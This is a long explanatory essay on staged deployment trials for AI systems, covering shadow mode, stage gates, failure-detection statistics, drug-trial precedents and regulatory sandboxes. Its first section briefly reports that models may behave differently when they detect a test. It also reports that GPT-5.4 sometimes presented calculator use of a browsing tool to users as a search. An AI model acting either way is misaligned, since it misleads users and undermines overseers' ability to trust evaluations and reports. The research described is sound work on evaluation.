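# Staged deployment trials as a way to find failures in AI systems

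## What a staged deployment trial is and what it can show

In a staged deployment trial, a developer, hospital or public body introduces an AI system to real use in steps, gathering evidence at each step before taking the next. The first steps reach few people, or none, under close supervision, which is relaxed as later steps reach more people. The aim is to find the system's failure modes (the ways in which it, or people's use of it, goes wrong) while they can harm only a few people. Drug trials, with their numbered phases, are the best-known precedent.

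Such trials exist because laboratory tests are a poor guide to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons. Test questions cover too few of the ways people will use a model. Testers choose many of the questions because these are likely to provoke failures, so the results reveal little about ordinary traffic. Models can also often tell a test from real work, and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's shorter account of the same research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic as a test, compared with almost 100% of the tasks in traditional test sets.

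The OpenAI researchers tried to close the gap by imitating deployment. They took recorded ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real traffic after release. Across several models, the median forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5. But GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web-browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one.

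Releasing the system to everyone would reveal the true rates but also expose everyone to them. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early on, people can easily change a technology but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (retold in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later, when everyone could see the pollution, change had become very hard.

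Collingridge did not expect better prediction to help. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) develops this into a case for gradual introduction. It argues for treating every new technology as an experiment on society, monitoring it, and expanding its use deliberately. A staged trial applies this approach to a single system.

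Croy fairly objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody knows at the start how large the mistakes will be, so nobody can say how much to spend on it. Nor would anyone in 1908 have known to monitor the air. Staged trials share that weakness, because they reveal only what someone measures or notices. People can also learn from a trial and still lose the ability to correct the problems they find. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted people to keep alternatives open as well as to watch for errors. A hospital that dismisses its typists during a trial of dictation software has given up its alternative before it has the results.

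### The steps

Staged deployment trials often share four steps, though not every trial has all of them and the names vary. In medicine, a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found inconsistent terms for the first step and no formal guidance on how to carry it out, according to a summary in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

That first step is shadow mode, also called silent deployment, in which the system runs on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an example from Britain's National Health Service. The evaluators hid the system's output from radiologists and clinicians, reviewed it afterwards, and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. Software teams do much the same with updates. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes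 a scheme in which a new version runs beside the old one on the same live inputs, and engineers measure how much their outputs differ while only the old version controls anything.

Shadow mode is safe because nobody acts on the system's output, but this also means it can't show how people will respond to that output. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing medical AI, names three harms that can arise once clinicians see the output: alert fatigue, in which they start ignoring warnings because there are so many; overloaded workflows; and automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine gave it. Conversational systems are also hard to test in shadow mode, because after the first reply the user is responding to the live system and the hidden one has no real conversation to continue.

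A pilot is real use limited to a few sites, users or months. People now act on the system's output, so a pilot can reveal their errors as well as the system's. In a phased rollout, the operator extends the system to a growing share of users or places, and each expansion depends on the results of the previous one. Software companies often combine a rollout with an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. The last step is general use, when anyone eligible can have the system. Evidence still comes in through post-market surveillance, the search for harms after a product has entered general use.

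A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and not a fifth step. It is a programme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a product for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, companies usually apply to join, the regulator admits a group of perhaps four to twenty, and testing lasts from three months to two years. A company inside a sandbox might run its product in any of the first three ways. The differences are these:

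- Shadow mode keeps the output away from people, whereas a sandbox may let it reach them under a regulator's eye.
- An ordinary pilot has to obey all the usual rules, and may have no regulator watching.
- A phased rollout grows as results come in, while a sandbox ends on a date.
- In general use the product has to stand on its own legally. A sandbox protects only the companies that the regulator admits, and only within its own jurisdiction, so a waiver from Utah is no defence in California.

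### Stage gates

A stage gate turns a series of steps into a trial. It is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the trial may move to its next stage. Suppose a hospital is testing a system that drafts discharge letters. It needs a measured outcome, such as the share of letters with a wrong drug dose, as judged by a pharmacist who checks every letter, and a threshold, say 1 in 1,000. It also needs a stopping rule, which sets when to look at the results and what ends the trial. For example, the hospital might halt at the first wrong dose and otherwise decide after 3,000 letters. Finally, someone must have the power to stop the trial, and should not need permission from whoever is selling or sponsoring the system.

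Fixing the rule in advance matters because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always find one that the system meets. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose gates of this kind for hospital AI but have not yet tested them in a trial. Each move to a new phase would require acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure, and a written record of remaining risks. They add that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify going live, which follows from the limits of shadow mode.

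The named owner matters because, unless someone is assigned the job of stopping the deployment, nobody may have it. Unlike a drug trial, the introduction of a technology often has no identifiable experimenter. Van de Poel observes that engineers, companies and governments share the work, with no clear division of responsibility.

### Kinds of failure

It helps to sort failures by what it takes to reveal them.

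- Frequent errors: the system is wrong often enough for a few hundred uses to show it. Shadow mode can catch these before anyone relies on the output.
- Workflow failures: the output may be right, but it arrives too late, interrupts other work, or meets people who ignore it or trust it too much. These need real users.
- Rare severe events: a serious harm that occurs once in many thousands of uses. Whether a trial meets one depends mostly on the trial's size.
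- Slow harms: damage that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts, such as the gradual loss of a skill that people no longer practise. Van de Poel gives an extreme case from another field. More than fifty years of nuclear power amount to very little experience with waste that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.
- Harms that appear only at scale: one car does not foul a city's air, and one applicant with an AI-written letter does not swamp an employer. A small trial cannot produce such harms, however long it runs.
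- Deliberate misuse: someone who wants to abuse a system has little reason to do it during a small trial with many observers, and may not get in at all.
- Changes in the system after the trial: the developer updates the model, connects it to new tools, or alters its instructions, and the earlier evidence then describes a different product. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions complicate the comparison.

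One event can belong under several of these headings. A successful attack, for instance, may also be a rare severe event.

### How many uses it takes

For failures that strike single uses at random, simple arithmetic gives the size of trial needed. Let p be the probability that a failure occurs in any one use. A use passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is what remains:

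1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 uses, there is about a 95% chance that it will occur at least once in a trial of 3,000 uses, since the chance that it never occurs is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. The table gives the chance of seeing a failure for other failure rates and trial sizes.

| Failure rate | 300 uses | 3,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
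| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A 3,000-use pilot will therefore probably miss a 1-in-100,000 failure, yet a product with a million uses a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Larger samples can catch rarer failures, but they will still probably miss the rarest ones. OpenAI warns that a million simulated conversations are unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the formula, the chance is just under 10%.

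The same expression also gives an upper bound on the failure rate p when n uses have produced no failures. The usual convention is to take the largest p that would give no failures at least 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. For the discharge letters, 3,000 drafts without a wrong dose put the bound at 1 in 1,000, which is equal to the threshold.

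Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations with no reported deaths or lost limbs from injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. These figures are worst cases rather than estimates. The true rate might have been far lower, but the series were too small to show it.

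Clean results are also weaker evidence when the harm in question is rarer. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a run of 520 test prompts with no failures favours a failure rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by about 14 to 1. The same result favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

The 95% figure applies only to a single run whose length the team chose beforehand. A team that restarts its count after every failure, without repairing anything, will eventually get 3,000 clean uses in a row. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, this takes about 19,000 uses on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that avoids this problem and covers the more realistic case in which testing has already found several kinds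 of failure. The method bounds the probability that the next use will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. The team can check this bound as often as it likes without making it invalid, and can stop testing as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold. It does not account for severity, so an unlikely new failure could still be a terrible one.

Both the detection formula and the rule of three assume that uses are independent and that someone recognises each failure when it happens. The first assumption is doubtful when a few people or sites supply most of the uses. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, a 1-in-1,000 failure is seen only once in 2,000 uses on average, and the trial needs about 6,000 uses instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting it. If everyone believes a wrong answer, the trial will not detect it however many uses it includes.

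### External validity and informed consent

External validity is the degree to which a trial's result holds for other people, places, times or scales. A bound on the failure rate from 3,000 uses applies to uses like those 3,000. If the pilot's users were enthusiasts, or its sites were unusually well staffed, the failure rate elsewhere may be higher, and a bigger pilot of the same sort would not correct the error. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ from real ones in a known way, but in practice the difference is often unknown until the system reaches the new setting.

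Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who knows what a trial involves and what it risks. Medical research relies on it, but van de Poel doubts that trials of new technologies can rely on it as much, because organisers may be unable to identify everyone affected, a single refusal could block a project that benefits many, and nobody can inform people of risks that are still unknown. He instead asks that people know about the experiment, that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and that those affected be able to influence it and to withdraw. Withdrawal is hardest to offer to a bystander, someone exposed to a system under trial who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian on a street where a company is testing driverless cars.

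## Phased drug trials and their use as a model for AI

Developers test a new drug on people in phases, starting with a few volunteers and ending with everyone who takes the drug once it is on sale. Researchers have proposed similar phases for AI, especially in medicine. Whether this approach would work for AI depends on what the phases do for drugs and how often harms go undetected.

### The four phases

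Before phase 1, the developer tests the drug on cells and animals and uses the results to choose a first dose for humans. A regulator and an ethics committee then have to approve the trial.

| Phase | Main question | Typical size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and what are the side effects? | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Sometimes a placebo |
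| 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | Up to a few hundred | Often a placebo or another dose |
| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms, compared with a placebo or the usual treatment? | Several hundred to several thousand | A randomised control group |
| 4 | What else happens in general use? | Thousands to millions | Varies, often none |

These sizes are rough, and trials for rare diseases can be much smaller. Within phase 1, a small group usually takes a low dose first, and the organisers check the results before the next group takes a higher one. The company decides whether early results justify the cost of a bigger trial, though the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) can block the trial. After phase 3, the regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug.

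Drug trials use a control group because patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug. Random assignment stops doctors from steering sicker patients into one group. In a large trial, it also tends to make the groups alike in ways nobody thought to measure.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial with most of these features. The trial, called APPROVe, tested whether taking the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, for three years would keep bowel polyps from returning. A computer randomly assigned 2,586 patients to a daily rofecoxib tablet or an identical placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they had. Outside specialists, who also didn't know, decided which reported illnesses counted as heart attacks, strokes or other clots.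 An external safety board met periodically to review the data, with help from a statistician who knew the group assignments. The board could recommend ending the trial, but had to judge when to do so because the plan contained no formal stopping rule.

### TGN1412: a harm that animal tests missed

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates T cells, a type of immune cell. Six received the drug and two received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who took over their care, reports that within 90 minutes all six men given the drug had a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing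 kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

The dose of TGN1412 was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, according to Attarwala's review *TGN1412* (2010). *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* traces the cytokine storm to a kind of memory T cell that carries the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys used. Testing more of these monkeys would therefore not have helped. Attarwala gives an earlier explanation, that the target molecule differed slightly between the species, but *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work found it identical.

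Phase 1 limited the harm to six people rather than hundreds, but it could have been limited to one if the organisers had left more time between infusions. They started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first, while the severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after a dose. Attarwala writes that the sixth man received the drug after the first had already begun to react. There had also been hints of the danger, since the monkeys' cytokine levels had risen a little and the trial's own briefing document mentioned the possibility of a cytokine reaction.

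A government inquiry under the immunologist Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, as Day (2006) reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. These included dosing volunteers in sequence and getting outside expert advice on high-risk drugs, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. Any staged trial needs to limit how quickly people are exposed in each stage, as well as how many. If the next person is exposed before the last one's reaction could have appeared, the stage works much like exposing everyone at once.

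Trials may need to proceed very slowly to catch harms that take a long time to appear. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human dose, and a pilot with 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, had shown no liver damage. In the 13th week of a phase 2 trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The organisers promptly stopped the drug for everyone, but patients had already taken harmful amounts before anyone had a symptom. Seven more developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with transplants. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks for longer, the animals began to get sick from about the 12th week.

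### Rofecoxib: a harm that looked like ordinary illness

Rofecoxib went on sale in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had used it, because the APPROVe trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Bresalier and colleagues counted 46 patients with confirmed clots in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. Allowing for time in treatment, the risk was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

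Although this harm was not especially rare, it was hard to see because older people often have heart attacks anyway, and no doctor could tell from a single case that rofecoxib was the cause. The detection formula in the previous section is little help when a failure looks like ordinary bad luck. Only a large comparison can reveal such a failure. Most of the trials on which the FDA bases its approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose a trial gives rofecoxib to 500 patients and a placebo to 500 others for six months, so that each group supplies 250 patient-years. At the rates in APPROVe, 1.50 and 0.78 clots per 100 patient-years, there would be about four cases in the rofecoxib group and two in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance.

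The trials also largely left out the people most at risk. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the trials' designs gave patients with heart disease little chance to take part. Yet in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of patients aged 65 and over who were prescribed arthritis medicines were also prescribed heart disease medicines.

An early warning came from VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. More of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks. But *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The investigators suggested that naproxen was protective. The answer eventually came from a trial about bowel polyps, which *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib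 (Vioxx)* calls "an unexpected source".

It's disputed how much sooner rofecoxib's risk could have been found. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants. By December 2000, 21 of these trials had finished, and together they showed a rate of clots or death 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo, HealthDay reported. Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge noted that all of the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company. That is a reason for caution, although APPROVe also found a higher risk. The 2005 APPROVe paper said that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. The journal corrected the analysis the next year, and its statistical consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006).

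Ordinary medical records might have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk sooner than a new trial. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records of patients on rofecoxib who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. It compared each patient's prescriptions in the three months before the event with those in earlier periods, and found a raised risk using two years of records. A second method, which compared these patients with similar people who had stayed well, needed three years. Both methods found an increase over the whole period, but their estimates differed widely, at 83% for the first and 18% for the second. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to search for many harms from many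 drugs and sort out the false alarms.

Rofecoxib was unusual in its scale, but late discoveries are common. Nicholas Downing, Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications as safety events. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 123 events affecting 32% of the products, with a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first event. Only three of the 123 were withdrawals. Most of these drugs were still worth having, and a new warning can make a useful drug safer. But for about a third of the products, the trials before approval had missed something that the FDA later thought doctors or patients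 should know.

### Phases for medical AI

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, worked out an early version of the phases for hospital AI:

- Phase 0: developers find out what users need, check the data, and build and test the algorithm on limited data sets.
- Phase 1: they tune it for its setting. With a system that flags possible disease, for example, they choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cases. They also try it on clinicians with invented cases, to see whether it overloads them or wins too much trust.
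- Phase 2: the intended users try it in a medical setting, perhaps in a pilot. The measure is often an intermediate one, such as how far doctors' decisions agree with treatment guidelines.
- Phase 3: a large trial, randomised if possible, measures patients' health. It compares clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, because most tools assist a person rather than replace one.
- Phase 4: the hospital watches for a decline in performance as its patients, data and software change.

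Park and colleagues add that developers ideally should not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. All six researchers worked for IBM, which was developing medical AI at the time.

*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) gives hospitals a simpler scheme with four phases: safety; efficacy; effectiveness and comparison to an existing standard; and monitoring. In the safety phase for the discharge letters from the previous section, pharmacists might look for dangerous errors in drafts that nobody sends. In the efficacy phase, a few trained doctors would use the drafts, to see whether the tool can produce good letters under favourable conditions. The third phase would test whether ordinary wards with the tool send better letters than wards without it. In the fourth, the checks would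 continue after every ward had the tool.

An AI tool has high efficacy if careful users get good results from it, but its effectiveness can still be low if busy users on a night shift do not read its drafts.

Others have changed the number of steps. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*, from South Korea, has six because it puts an ethics review and the creation of data sets before anything that resembles a drug phase. A phased framework also needs a rule for when a tool may leave a phase. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* ends the pilot with a decision to expand, revise or stop. The hospital specifies beforehand what evidence of safety, benefit and fit with the workflow it requires, and the tool's use may expand only if the pilot provides that evidence.

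One advantage AI has over drugs is that it can be tested in shadow mode. A hospital can run a diagnostic system on thousands of real patients before its output affects their care, whereas researchers can only learn how a drug affects patients by giving it to them.

Few developers go as far as phase 3. The main finding of one recent analysis is its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The analysis argues that existing rules do not require trials that show better patient outcomes across different hospitals and groups.

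### Where the analogy fails

A drug sold in a pharmacy has the same active ingredient as the one tested in its phase 3 trial, but a developer can update an AI system during a trial or the week after it ends. Park and colleagues concede that a system that keeps learning may need to repeat several phases at once. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues go further in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), calling conventional randomised trials "ill-suited" to clinical AI because they are slow and designed for a product that doesn't change.

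Defenders of trials reply that organisers can either freeze the system until the trial ends or make the trial more flexible. Freezing the system gives a clear result, but about a version that may by then be out of date. In an adaptive trial, a more flexible design, the organisers set out in advance how they may change course as results come in, for example by dropping a dose that does badly. Fosset and colleagues would combine adaptive trials with constant monitoring, and specify which warning signs should trigger a new formal trial. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, would let the system keep learning from its users during the trial, under continuous checks.

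The proposal fits the way developers work, but it changes what the trial can show. In an ordinary adaptive trial, the drug stays the same while the trial plan changes. If the treatment changes too, a good average result is evidence that the whole process of updating and checking works. It is weaker evidence about the latest version, which may have a new fault and only a few days of data.

A drug also has a defined use and a dose. Narrow AI tools differ only modestly from drugs in how defined their use is, since a system that reads chest X-rays has a defined use too, and doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes. Dose is harder to match. The nearest equivalent is probably how much the system may do without a person's agreement. It might first suggest a prescription, then draft one for a doctor to sign, and finally issue one alone. Organisers can raise that level in steps, as they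 raise a dose. But the last step also removes a safeguard, the doctor's signature, so a good record at one level may be a poor guide to the next.

Finally, giving one patient a drug rarely affects another patient, so most drug trials can safely ignore such effects, although antibiotics are an exception because their use breeds resistance. In AI trials, the problem arises immediately. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool on Monday's patients may learn from it and treat Tuesday's patients differently, even if the trial has assigned them to care without the tool. This makes the two groups' results more alike, so the trial underestimates the tool's effects, good or bad.

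The usual remedy is a cluster trial, which assigns whole wards or hospitals instead of patients. This costs statistical power, because patients in one ward resemble each other and each adds less new information. If every cluster has m patients, and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 patients to a ward and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so a trial that needed 1,000 patients would need 3,450. Park and colleagues also list the stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts without the tool and the sites then adopt it at different times, usually in random order. This makes a phased rollout an experiment, because the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Neither design helps when the effects spread beyond the sites, as they would if a tool changed how a whole profession trains its students.

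### Approval for general-purpose models

Some advocates of regulation want general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to pass phases like these before release, an idea often called an "FDA for AI". Its main appeal is that the developer would have to produce the evidence. A company that may sell a product until somebody else shows it is harmful has little reason to pay for a trial that might show harm. Drug companies run large randomised trials because they usually can't sell a new drug without them, and the three outcome trials among 1,357 AI devices suggest that developers seldom run such trials voluntarily. An approval body could also demand unpublished results and pool them, which might have revealed the danger of rofecoxib years earlier.

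The main difficulty in applying this model to AI is that regulators approve a drug for a particular use, after judging whether its benefits outweigh its risks for patients with a given condition at a given dose. A general-purpose model answers tax questions, writes software and keeps lonely people company, and each use would need its own outcome and its own control group. Such trials would also take too long. APPROVe was meant to treat each patient for three years, and a developer may replace a chatbot's model several times in that period. Drug trials mostly look for harm to the person taking the drug. Randomly assigning people to use a general-purpose model would not measure some of the worst possible harms, because they would fall on others, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model helped someone carry out.

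Drugs and AI models also differ in when the danger starts. An unapproved drug harms nobody while it is stored in a laboratory, but a company can use an unreleased model on its own systems for months. An approval rule that applied only at the point of sale would not cover that use.

A more workable approach would be for regulators to require trials for particular uses with measurable outcomes, such as medical advice, and to judge the model as a whole on other evidence, including attempts by experts to defeat its safeguards. The burden of proof would stay on the developer, and one sequence of phases would not have to cover everything. This would still be hard to enforce, because anyone could seek medical advice from a model approved only for tax questions.

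## Regulatory sandboxes, from British finance to the EU AI Act

Regulatory sandboxes are voluntary, unlike the trials a drug company must run before it can sell a new drug. Companies apply because they expect something in return, such as advice from the regulator, relief from a rule or protection from penalties. The regulator gets to watch a new product in limited use, which ought to be a good way to find failures early, but most of the published evidence is about how well the companies did afterwards.

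### The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, announced its sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applications in May 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), law professor Hilary Allen's review of the following decade, describes the basic offer to firms as a limited launch with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement. Firms have used it to test new ways of lending, investing, banking and paying.

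An applicant has to show that its product is new, could benefit customers and is ready to test, and that it needs the sandbox to test it. A firm without a licence gets one restricted to the test. The FCA can also explain how its rules apply to the product, waive some of them, or promise not to punish conduct it has agreed to in advance. It cannot waive Acts of Parliament. The firm and the FCA then agree on the number and type of customers, the length of the test (usually up to six months) and how the firm will protect customers from losses. The firm needs an exit plan to close the test without stranding its customers. Afterwards it reports its results and may apply for a full licence.

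These limits protect customers, but they also restrict which failures a test can reveal. A test with 300 payments will probably miss a fault that affects one payment in 1,000. An unsuitable pension may harm a customer decades after a six-month test. Safeguards can also hide failures. If a qualified adviser corrects automated investment advice before the customer sees it, the firm will not know how often the software was wrong unless it records the corrections.

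### Evidence that participants raised more money

The FCA reviewed its own sandbox in 2017 and, as Allen recounts, concluded that it had brought products to market faster, helped firms raise money, allowed more products to be tested, and let the FCA build in protection for consumers. The first three benefits go mainly to the firms. Part of the FCA's evidence for the fourth was that it had worked with firms to design safeguards, which does not show that the safeguards worked.

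Giulio Cornelli and other independent economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, later confirmed the effect on funding. The FCA admits firms in groups at different dates, so the economists could compare firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not, before and after each entry date. Entry was associated with a 15% increase in the capital a firm raised and a 50% increase in its probability of raising any.

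One objection is that the FCA picks promising firms, which would have attracted investors anyway. Comparing firms before and after entry only partly answers this, because a firm may apply just when it is about to look for money. It is also unclear what investors were responding to. The economists found the results consistent with a sandbox reducing uncertainty about a firm and the rules it faces. But Allen points out that they did not rule out a simpler explanation, that admission works as a stamp of approval from the FCA. If so, investors may have paid little attention to what the test found.

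Cornelli and colleagues were cautious about drawing a policy conclusion, because sandboxes often cost public money and helping young firms raise capital is only one goal, alongside consumer welfare and financial stability.

### What regulators learned

Allen's main complaint is that research of this kind doesn't show whether sandboxes have improved regulation, or whether the new products help anyone except the firms that sell them. Evidence of the sandboxes' value as trials is also lacking. Allen's account of the ten years of evidence names no product that the FCA stopped or repaired because of something found in a sandbox test.

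The FCA's sandbox may well have exposed failures that were never made public. A firm that drops a bad idea after three months has little reason to publicise it, and the FCA deals with firms individually. If failures stay private, other companies can repeat them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the sandbox is finding any.

More detailed evidence comes from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied how provincial securities regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. As Allen reports, Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one familiar from ordinary securities trading, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction. This is discouraging because a sandbox is supposed to reveal unfamiliar risks before they cause such harm.

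Allen offers some reasons to expect this. Companies volunteer for a sandbox, so regulators learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law and need no special treatment. They also learn nothing about firms that insist the law does not apply to them, which may be the ones that most need watching. The regulator then chooses among the volunteers, often without clear published criteria, and may want the firms it chooses to succeed. Deirdre Ahern, another legal scholar, warns that the regulator can become a "cheerleader". It may also come to see risks as a firm does if that firm supplies most of its information.

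Allen argues that regulators can talk to new firms without relaxing any rules, in response to the objection that a regulator with no contact with these firms would know even less. A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance supports this argument. It found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had also significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs.

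That evidence is strongest for legal questions, such as which licence a product requires. Conversation is a poorer substitute for testing how customers will behave. A company can describe its chatbot to a regulator in detail without either of them knowing whether users will believe the chatbot's mistakes.

### Britain's AI Airlock

In 2024, the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, began a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. The first products included software that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report and a tool that answers clinicians' questions using medical guidelines. Language models can invent facts, so one problem for such products is detecting false statements before they affect patients. Another participant was working on how hospitals could monitor installed AI tools for declines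 in performance.

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, launched a version for mental health. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), developers, clinicians and people who have had mental health problems will help identify what evidence regulators should ask for. NICE will use a unit where it can test new evaluation methods without affecting its live decisions. The charity Wellcome is funding the wider programme.

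Much of the work therefore concerns how to test a product, and mental health products need that work. A stage gate for a therapy chatbot requires a measured outcome, but the right one isn't obvious. If a trial measured only users' average symptoms, a chatbot could improve them and pass while occasionally giving a suicidal person terrible advice.

The new Airlock can do little to limit exposure, though, because many products were in general use before the trial. The MHRA cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Whether such a chatbot legally counts as a medical device depends on its purpose. The people most at risk may be using one whose developer never applies to the Airlock.

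### Two routes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, wrote sandboxes into law. It places special duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Developers can test a system on real people before release, either in a supervised sandbox (Articles 57 to 59) or outside one (Articles 60 and 61). If they meet the conditions, the test does not legally count as putting the system on the market.

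Calling a product a "beta" does not have the same effect. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that even a system supplied free may count as being on the market. The Act exempts much research and development before release, but the exemption expressly excludes real-world testing.

| | Supervised sandbox | Testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible systems | Innovative AI systems, high-risk or not | High-risk systems |
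| Approval | The company and the authority agree on a plan | The authority approves the company's plan, but 30 days of silence can count as approval |
| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| Fines under the Act | None if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | No special protection |
| Consent | Safeguards agreed with the authority | Required, with an exception for law enforcement |
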